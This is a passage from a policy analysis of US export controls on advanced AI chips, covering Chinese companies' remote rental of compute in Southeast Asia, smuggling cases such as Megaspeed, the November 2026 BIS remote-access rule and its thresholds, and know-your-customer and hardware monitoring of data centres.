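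Lawyers said the arrangement was entirely legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nobody had to apply for a licence, so no official had occasion to ask Indosat who would be using the chips. An official who did ask might have found out before the racks left California.

Other deals were much larger. Tan reports that in December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract with a Japanese provider to use 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. TechSpot says Chinese companies moved steadily towards such data centres after the H20 restriction of April 2025. That restriction thus seems to have pushed customers towards renting better chips.

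### Data centres of their own

A Chinese company could also buy chips for a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. This was generally lawful until the headquarters rule of November 2023, because the October 2022 controls depended on where the chips were sent.

BIS then accidentally made its own rule unclear. In January 2025 it moved the requirement for the most advanced chips into a new worldwide licensing system, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the new system. Exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did on 31 May 2026, more than a year later, and added that legitimate data centres could for now continue to use and service the chips they already had.

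A subsidiary that bought chips without a licence during that year was therefore breaking the rules, though it might have believed otherwise. There is little public evidence about how many chips Chinese companies own abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate of remote computing power combines data centres that Chinese companies built abroad with ones they rent, so it does not give a separate figure for either.

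### Megaspeed's missing chips

Smuggling a restricted chip into China is illegal under American law. The largest case so far involving a cloud provider is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with data centres in Malaysia. A Bloomberg investigation, quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia located equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as possibly diverted.

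A gap in an inventory does not show where the missing chips went. Some may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

American officials say they began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and visited the company in June 2025 with Singaporean law enforcement (CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026)). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But the Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. Singapore's prime minister said the next day that his country was also still investigating (AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*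 (2026)).

Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections and takes export law seriously. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

If the allegations are true, Megaspeed broke the law to supply something it could mostly have supplied legally by keeping the chips in Malaysia and renting them to Chinese customers. Some customers may still prefer smuggled chips, because a company that has the hardware in China does not have to send its data abroad and no foreign provider can disconnect it. This may be why smuggling continued alongside renting.

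In a more specific allegation, prosecutors say employees of the American server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly claims that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. The only count backed by a plea deal is the 1,776 chips in a much smaller case, Hao Global.

### How much renting, how much smuggling

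Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's calculating speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a B200 counts as about two and a half. INF Tech's chips come to roughly 6,000 on this measure. The published estimates for China as a whole are far higher:

| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Chips used remotely, spring 2026 | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
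| King | Chips rented from cloud providers, spring 2026 | Probably about 670,000 | 670,000–9 million |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Chips smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |

To estimate remote use, ChinaTalk listed known and reported data centres, gave each a plausible range of sizes, and added a multiplier for undiscovered ones. It then drew values at random from these ranges many times and took the median total. The largest uncertainty came from a data centre that Oracle and ByteDance share in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk also asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, but none would say.

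King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set wider limits. Her lower limit adds up what journalists and companies have reported. For the upper limit, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which left 16 million. She then subtracted what the leading American AI developers use and sorted out the remaining buyers, which left about 9 million. Chinese companies could have rented that many only by outbidding all other customers, so the lower limit is much more informative.

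Epoch AI estimated smuggling from both ends of the trade. To estimate how many chips left lawful supply chains, it compiled public allegations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this for claims that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for undetected cases, with a central assumption that a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The median estimate was about 530,000.

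For the other end, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, and added an allowance for deals without brokers. This gave about 700,000 chips. The final estimate of 660,000 combines the two estimates.

The assumed detection rate is the weakest part. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. Supermicro and Megaspeed also account for nearly 90% of the computing power in the list of allegations. Five of the cases appear in both methods, so the two support each other less than they seem to.

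The estimate for sellers builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data unreliable. ChinaTalk used a similar model, and its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public, so another indictment could change any of these estimates by as much.

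Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference of more than $3 billion, but countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

Chinese companies have probably obtained at least as much computing power by renting chips as by smuggling them, but the estimated ranges overlap too much to be sure. Either way, catching every smuggler would have left a very large lawful supply. Chinese developers seem able to use the rented chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. Training needs fast connections between the chips in a data centre, not between the data centre and developers in China, and Alibaba and ByteDance already train models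 on rented chips.

### The 2024 proposal and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal would have given officials some of the information that ChinaTalk could not get, but more than two years later ChinaTalk was still calling on the government to implement it. It would have covered only American companies and their resellers, not an Indonesian company like Indosat that rents out its own machines.

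A year later, in its last days, the administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and also covered some AI models. Close allies such as Japan faced no limit on imports, but most other countries faced a cap on the total performance of the chips they could import between 2025 and 2027.

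Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the cap as 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could get up to twice as many by adopting controls like those of the United States. Cloud companies vetted by the US government could build data centres there without using up the cap.

The rule would have limited renting mainly by capping the number of chips available to rent. That might have worked in Malaysia, where Chinese customers wanted very large data centres. It might not have stopped the INF Tech deal, which would have used only about 12 percent of Indonesia's cap, and Tencent's provider in Japan would have faced no cap. The caps would have burdened every country they covered, including those with no Chinese customers.

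In May 2025 the Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, which removed the country caps before anything had replaced them. BIS warned that month about military and weapons uses, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial rentals.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had meanwhile been trying to give BIS clearer powers. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

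Senators from both parties had introduced their own version in December 2025, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate had not voted by the end of July 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Freshfields thought the bill had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

Neither version contains an actual ban. Each would let BIS require licences for remote access and leave BIS to decide which items and users to cover. They differ over how much power to give it:

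| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including Hong Kong and Macau |
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Services | Any network connection | Rented infrastructure only |

The last difference could create a new way round the law. A customer that rents infrastructure installs its own software on the machines. On a managed platform, the provider runs the machines and supplies tools for training a model on them. The Senate version does not mention managed platforms, but *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, points out that a Chinese developer could do the same training on one. IAPS recommends adding them to the bill, which seems sensible because providers could otherwise avoid the law by offering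 the same chips through a managed platform.

The House version has the opposite problem, because it is broad enough to cover ordinary online software and AI models that foreigners use through a website. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it needed a licence to export two of its models or transfer them to foreign nationals. IAPS says it was unclear whether the requirement applied to people who only used the models online, but Anthropic shut off access anyway. BIS's 2014 opinion suggests that using a model online is not an export. The House version would give BIS authority over such use, so IAPS wants Congress to spell out the limits.

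### A gap partly left open by choice

Dave McCormick, one of the Senate sponsors, said that BIS had no authority to require a licence when someone trained a model by remote access. He was right about chips inside the United States. For chips in other countries, as Tan notes, BIS could have used licence conditions, though it would first have had to require licences for countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia.

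Tan lists several reasons why officials may have held back. American intelligence agencies might learn about Chinese AI from companies that use American clouds. Washington can also use the threat of cutting off access as a bargaining tool, but only once. Data-centre owners might turn to Chinese chips if American ones came with too many obligations, although China has few to export. And China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earths after the United States extended its controls to more Chinese subsidiaries.

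The risk of retaliation is serious, but the intelligence argument is weaker. If Tan is right that Chinese companies rent abroad partly to avoid American surveillance, American intelligence learns the least from the route they use most. Waiting also has a drawback, because ending a rental stops future use but the customer keeps any model it has already trained and downloaded.

Pressure to act increased in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well as the latest American ones on standard tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. A few days later, BIS's enforcement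 staff began a review.

Enforcement staff began listing the countries where smugglers obtained chips for China, which was ordinary enforcement work. They also listed the countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely, which was unusual because remote use was legal. The department had already shelved draft rules that included limits on sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Staff could map the rentals, but they had no general rule to enforce against them until November, when BIS issued one on remote access.

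## The United States rule of November 2026 on remote access

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an enforceable rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. For example, a Malaysian data centre can no longer buy 1,000 American chips and rent them all to a company in Shanghai without the US government's permission.

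### Who needs a licence, and when

The control depends on where the customer is headquartered and applies wherever the data centre is. Its main targets are in places such as Malaysia that are not under embargo, although Johnson described it as covering data centres in embargoed countries. A Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data centre operator cannot avoid it by renting to a local reseller that serves the Shanghai company.

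Under the rule, sellers and data centres should investigate who owns or controls their customers. Strong suspicion counts as knowledge, so a server maker whose buyer's only customer is in Shanghai could hardly claim not to know who would use the chips.

The rule also covers buyers who change their plans after delivery. Suppose the Malaysian data centre buys its chips to serve local banks, then rents them to the Shanghai company two years later. The American seller has done nothing wrong, but the rule treats the new use as an in-country transfer, and the data centre's owner or operator must get a licence for it. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies even to an owner who had no part in the original purchase.

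The rule also covers chips built into other products. A foreign-made product is normally outside US jurisdiction if it contains only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters cannot rely on this exception when they know of a forbidden use. Kongsberg's controllers reached the Soviet Union inside French and Italian machines, but a restricted chip inside a foreign-made server still needs an American licence.

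Data centres already supplying these companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. New sales needed a licence from 19 November, although Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reported that the whole rule would start after 90 days. Some shipments already in transit had a separate 30-day grace period.

A data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like losing access to new chips than paying a fine. BIS may have chosen this threat because it has weaker powers over a data centre that keeps serving an existing customer. Such a data centre has not received a chip or changed how it uses one, so it would be hard to show that a transfer had taken place.

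The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show each user. BIS exempted these systems because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance can therefore keep using chips in Malaysia to select videos for TikTok. But the same chips can train a language model, so a data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. American officials faced a similar problem with the computer at the Kama River truck factory.

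### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

This gives BIS a licence to attach conditions to, which it lacked when Indosat bought its 2,300 chips for INF Tech. BIS could now require Indosat to identify its customers and list its remote users, as the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register does for some other sales.

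Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are due monthly. Garekar expects the exemption to create a two-tier market in Singapore, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import chips freely while local operators wait for licences.

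Despite the exemption, an American cloud company in Malaysia needs a licence if it knows that the chips will supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese customer. This requirement matters in Johor, where Oracle and ByteDance share a data centre. But an American company that says it has no such customers can import chips without an official reviewing the sale first, so BIS will depend heavily on the reports.

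The rule also restricts a possible substitute for renting Nvidia's chips. A Chinese company could design its own AI chip, have a factory in Taiwan make it, and install it in a data centre in a third country. Factories and packaging companies already had to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips unless they could show otherwise. The rule leaves designers in countries where AI chips need a licence with fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

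### Why the licence attaches to the chip

BIS said in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which the November rule rests, deals mainly with exports, re-exports and transfers of items. The rule therefore restricts the supply of chips for rental services instead of requiring a license for the rental itself. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that this narrows BIS's old position without entirely overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting BIS regulate remote access directly, as Latham & Watkins explain.

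The rule controls the chip, and a chip that stays in the United States is never exported, so the rule seems to leave ByteDance free to keep renting from Oracle's American data centres. Some Chinese companies might move their work there, where American agencies can watch them more easily, but they would still get the computing power.

The approach also depends on American jurisdiction over goods made elsewhere, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. The United States claims that jurisdiction through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods that rely on American technology or equipment. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps its worldwide claim of jurisdiction over advanced chips.

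Commerce used its powers under the 2018 act to issue the rule without first inviting comments. The public has until 19 January 2027 to respond, and BIS may then change the rule. According to BIS, officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule's authorship may not matter in court, since Commerce still issued it, but it could matter in practice because BIS's staff have to interpret and enforce a text that other officials drafted.

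### The dispute over older rentals

The rule also includes claims about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November, and Morrison Foerster considers them contestable. If some of those arrangements already needed a licence, BIS could penalise companies that thought they were acting lawfully.

The dispute probably depends on the headquarters rule of November 2023. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS said that exporting chips "to" companies headquartered in D:5 countries required a licence. The November 2026 text describes the same requirement as covering chips exported "for" them. Indosat bought the chips and kept them in Indonesia, so nobody exported them to INF Tech. But Indosat bought them only after securing INF Tech as a customer, so BIS could argue that the seller had exported them for INF Tech.

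Providers have a good argument that the earlier controls did not cover these rentals, since BIS had told them twice that supplying computing power was not an export. BIS also calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and gives existing services 90 days to apply. Neither the extension nor the 90 days would seem necessary if the rentals were already covered.

The May guidance does not settle the matter. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the leniency towards existing data centres was for "bona fide" operators whose activities were consistent with the export regulations. It is disputed whether renting to Chinese companies met that condition. BIS has a much stronger case where a buyer lied to get the chips or owned them on behalf of a Chinese company.

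### How much computing power is "significant"?

The limit is 12 million TPP. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can supply up to 757 H100s without a licence under this control. It would reach the limit with roughly 300 of the newer B200s.

Developers often train models with 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of that speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 757 H100s would then perform:

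757 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The same assumptions give a rough idea of what larger rentals could do:

| Rental | H100-equivalents | Compared with the limit | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most H100s allowed without a licence | 757 | Just under | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | 1,000 | 1.3 times | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | About 6,000 | 8 times | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
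| Tencent in Japan | About 37,500 | 50 times | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size would take about 32,000 H100s 90 days, and would take the limit of 757 H100s more than ten years. The limit therefore rules out the largest training runs by a wide margin. Tencent's contract in Japan was big enough for one.

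Smaller runs can still produce capable models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100. At that rate, 757 H100s could train the model in five months. The rule limits how much computing power a data centre supplies at once, but not how long a customer can use it. As chips and training methods improve, a fixed limit will allow more capable models or catch more ordinary rentals, much as the computer speed limits of the 1990s did.

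The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between two of its own linked sites. The definition also implies that chips at unconnected sites are not counted together. A Chinese company could then rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and have 7,000, more than nine times the limit, without any provider exceeding it.

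Splitting work this way suits running finished models or many small experiments. It is much harder for a single large training run, in which the chips must exchange data constantly. A customer could try to connect the ten sites itself, which might turn them into linked data centres, but the providers might not know that it had done so. Splitting could replace only part of what Chinese companies had been renting. By ChinaTalk's central estimate, they were using about a million H100-equivalents remotely in spring 2026, which would fill more than 1,300 unconnected sites at 757 each.

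The rule is less clear about whether BIS adds up different customers at the same site. Its summary refers to supplying "companies" from D:5 countries, which suggests a combined total, but its description of the licence requirement refers to "an entity". If three Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from one data centre, together they exceed the limit, though each is well under it. If BIS counts customers separately, a data centre could rent 9,000 H100s to a dozen unrelated Chinese companies without a licence. Adding them together would better fit a rule about what a data centre supplies, and would make hidden connections between customers matter less.

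Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on both the limit and the method of calculating the total. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Separation could make the total easier to check, but it could also let an operator divide Chinese customers among sites that each stay below the limit. That would be avoidance if the sites really were unconnected.

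### Can BIS run the system?

BIS has to review applications case by case and may receive many of them. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Each could need several shipments of chips, although American companies' projects can use the exemption. BIS must also find out when a data centre takes on new customers after delivery.

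BIS's recent record is not encouraging. It took more than a year to clarify its headquarters rule, and 17 months passed between the American visit to Megaspeed and the company's blacklisting. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. Less engagement could make violations harder to find, because tips from suppliers exposed more of the earlier cases than inspections did.

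Large rentals are at least easier for BIS to notice than the workstations it tried to track in the 1990s. Tencent's 15,000 chips need a large building with a lot of power and cooling, and most of the chips that Chinese companies want come from one manufacturer. The rule also makes sellers and data centres do much of the checking, and those that expect to need more chips have a reason to do it properly, because BIS can refuse their next licence. The capacity problem is more serious for small and scattered rentals, which the 12-million limit mostly does not cover.

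### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

The rule could lead to penalties for countries as well as companies. The Commerce Department says it will look for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports from them, adding licence requirements for chips or lowering their status in the US export control system.

On 12 November, before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). He was under pressure over whether companies were using Malaysia to get round the American controls. Six days later, he said data-centre operators should comply with the new rule (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

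The government also asked Washington to explain the rule, and said it would notify the 117 projects once it had officially received the requirements. By 24 November it was preparing an advisory about companies that the United States had blacklisted, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026).

Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and asking companies how it would affect them. They promised to act against companies that broke Singapore's laws, and said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' export controls. But Garekar reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations, particularly into Supermicro, despite repeated requests. An American threat to punish countries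 that tolerate evasion will cause more resentment if American agencies do not share evidence.

The first responses suggest that the threat is having some effect, as the threat of sanctions did in Japan in 1987. But statements and advisories are easy to issue, and around 1990 South Korea and Taiwan often seemed not to be carrying out their own detailed plans. If Malaysia passed its monitoring law and shared what it learned, that would be stronger evidence of an effect.

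Washington also has less to offer than it did in the 1980s, when it could reward neutral countries with faster licences. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given cooperative countries larger chip allowances, but BIS never enforced it. Singapore says it is exploring how to secure "trusted access" for its companies, and a faster route to licences might give it a reason to cooperate beyond fear of a penalty.

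### What the rule costs providers

Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk, and investors and lenders are reassessing them. On 17 November, the day after the rule's release, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company with data-centre business, fell by as much as 19 percent (EconoTimes, *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*, 2026).

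These figures do not measure the cost of the rule. The investment total includes data centres with no Chinese customers, and the share price reflects investors' fears on a single day. Because demand for AI chips is strong, a data centre that loses ByteDance may find another tenant, though perhaps at a lower price or after a wait.

Checking customers will be a more lasting expense. Garekar expects that every data centre in Singapore will have to audit its clients' direct and indirect owners, even if it has never knowingly served a Chinese company. The limit of 757 H100s should spare many small providers from needing a licence, but they still have to know enough about their customers to be sure they are under it. Large American cloud companies can spread this cost over far more customers and avoid the five-country licence, so the rule may help them take business from local competitors.

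### Would China turn to its own chips?

A Chinese developer that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has more reason to buy Chinese chips and adapt its software to them. It may then not return to Nvidia, and its Chinese suppliers may start to compete with American firms, as India did after the failed Cray sale.

The rule would bring Chinese chipmakers more customers, but this would help them less if their main limit is factory capacity. In that case, they can already sell most of what they make, and extra demand will raise prices before it raises output. Factory capacity seems to be the tighter limit for now, since China had few chips to export in 2026. Beijing was also trying to replace American chips long before this rule.

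The objection is therefore stronger over ten years than over two. In the short run, Chinese companies would lose computing power that their own industry could not replace. Later, they might depend less on American chips than if renting had stayed easy, and Washington would have less to threaten them with.

### Refusing access or supervising it

Some of the disagreement is about whether the United States should deny rented compute at all. BIS argues that companies from D:5 countries could use it to train or run models that help with weapons design, espionage and cyberattacks.

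The case for allowing rentals is that a foreign data centre's owner can monitor a customer and cut off its access, which nobody outside China can do with a smuggled or Chinese-made chip. A complete ban would give up this control over law-abiding customers and push other customers towards shell companies.

BIS can still approve applications under the rule, so the argument remains open. It could license a rental on condition that the data centre keeps records and reports certain kinds of work. This would resemble the monitored access to supercomputers that American officials considered in 1985. Those officials worried that the United States could not ask other countries to exclude Soviet users while allowing them supervised access at home. Malaysia could make a similar complaint now, since the rule seems to leave Chinese companies free to rent in the United States.

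Supervision would work best if military and commercial training runs looked different. A company that trains a general-purpose model to write software and answer customers' questions may be doing nothing suspicious, but the model might still be useful to an army.

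## What a cloud provider or a chip can reveal about the customer

Before the United States can refuse or supervise Chinese companies' rentals, somebody has to find out who is renting. Sellers and data centres have to do most of this work. They can question the customer, search company registers and monitor how the machines behave.

### Checking a customer, step by step

Banks use know-your-customer checks to keep out money launderers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies that rent out AI chips run similar checks on their customers. Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a Malaysian data centre for 2,000 H100s for six months.

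The data centre first collects the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and compares them with Singapore's company register. This identity check catches an invented company but not a shell company, whose papers are genuine even though it has no real business of its own.

The data centre then has to find out who owns the customer. Under American money-laundering rules, an owner is anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The test in the November rule is instead where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. If five Chinese investors each own 20 percent of the Singaporean company, none of them reaches 25 percent, and the company may have no parent. A hidden owner can also put the shares in someone else's name.

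Investigators can trace a company's owners with enough effort. C4ADS (2026) mapped the corporate structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer, but C4ADS is a specialist research group, and American officials were already scrutinising the importer. A data centre's sales staff have less time for such research and an incentive to win the contract.

If the Singaporean company plans to rent the chips to others, the data centre needs to know about those customers too. It can require their names in the contract, but it may have to rely on what the reseller tells it. A memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites recent reports that users linked to China had hidden behind intermediaries in countries with permissive rules (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*).

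The source of the customer's money is another clue. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental would cost about $17 million, and the data centre should ask where a new company with no other business got that much. Egan and Heim treat unclear funding as a warning sign. A Chinese parent company could disguise the source by lending the money through another company, but it would then have to deceive a bank as well.

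Providers have to keep checking customers after the contract starts, because customers change owners and ask for more chips. Egan and Heim suggest watching for connections from countries of concern and for large amounts of data going there. A user in Shanghai can hide their location by connecting through a machine in Singapore. Watching for large transfers works better for training data than for the trained model, which can be small enough to fit on a portable disk, as DeepSeek's V3 is at about 700 gigabytes.

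### What happened when banks made these checks

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the requirement before 1985, and few banks complied. That year the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split their money into smaller deposits. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

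It is hard to know how often shell companies deceive banks, because a deceived bank records the shell company as an ordinary customer. Shell companies caused enough trouble that a US Treasury rule required companies, from January 2024, to report who controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which were most of the companies the rule had covered.

The checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime.

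Data centres should find the job easier than banks do in one respect, because a money launderer can spread small sums across thousands of banks, whereas a company that wants thousands of connected chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far above the reporting threshold or far below it, so that few could avoid it by trimming an order. But they had in mind a threshold around the size of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and the November limit is much lower. Renting 757 H100s for a year at $2 per chip per hour costs about $13 million, which many AI start-ups can afford, so more customers will be close to the limit.

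### Why renting should be easier to control than selling

Egan and Heim argued that governments can control rented chips more precisely than sold ones. Once a chip has left the country, the seller cannot take it back or control what the buyer does with it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large system. A cloud provider already records each customer's use for billing and can reduce or end that use at any time. Controls could therefore target only the largest users, and officials could change the limits as the risks changed.

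One proposal was for the United States to restrict large rentals only for companies on the Entity List. It opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, on the grounds that a ban would take business from American cloud companies and push China towards its own chips. The November rule goes much further by covering companies from any D:5 country.

Egan and Heim would also limit a customer's total use over time, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the limit, whereas the November rule limits how much computing power a data centre supplies at once. If the limit were 2.8 million H100-hours, about what DeepSeek reported using to train V3, a customer with 757 H100s would trigger the first warning after 77 days and reach the limit after 154. A cumulative limit would catch a long rental that the November rule permits, though a customer could still avoid this limit by splitting its work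 among providers.

### A provider with no reason to help

Egan and Heim wrote mainly about American cloud companies, which must obey American law. Their argument is weaker for a Malaysian data centre whose biggest customer is Chinese and which already has all the chips it needs.

This provider can still measure use, because it knows how many chips each customer has even if it charges a flat monthly fee and doesn't track hours. But it doesn't want to share that information with BIS, and it can alter its own records.

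The cloud provider can also withdraw access, but it would lose its biggest customer. American officials can't withdraw access themselves. The chip's manufacturer can't lock it remotely either, whereas Japanese machine-tool makers can lock a lathe that someone has moved. Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

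The manufacturer can refuse to sell the provider more chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies chips' location and identity. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that providers must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

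This may well persuade growing companies. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server maker with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would certainly adopt the software if it helped customers get approved for chips. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

A provider that doesn't plan to expand has less to lose, because its existing chips will keep working without Nvidia's approval, although they will earn less as competitors install newer ones. Nvidia's programme is also at an early stage. The software monitors just over 100,000 chips, probably around 1 percent of the computing power sold since 2022. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement.

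### What the machines give away

A willing provider can learn a good deal without opening a customer's files, because it already knows which chips the customer has, for how long, how the network connects them, and how much power and network capacity they use. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 proposed methods for monitoring and controlling AI chips in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rated using billing and operating records as possible now.

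Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's speed gives the most calculation the customer could have done. The other measurements hint at the kind of work. In a large training run, the chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explains that power use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, about once a second. Running a finished model (inference) lacks some of the steps of training, and it usually needs less memory for a model of the same size because training stores extra numbers used to work out how to adjust the model.

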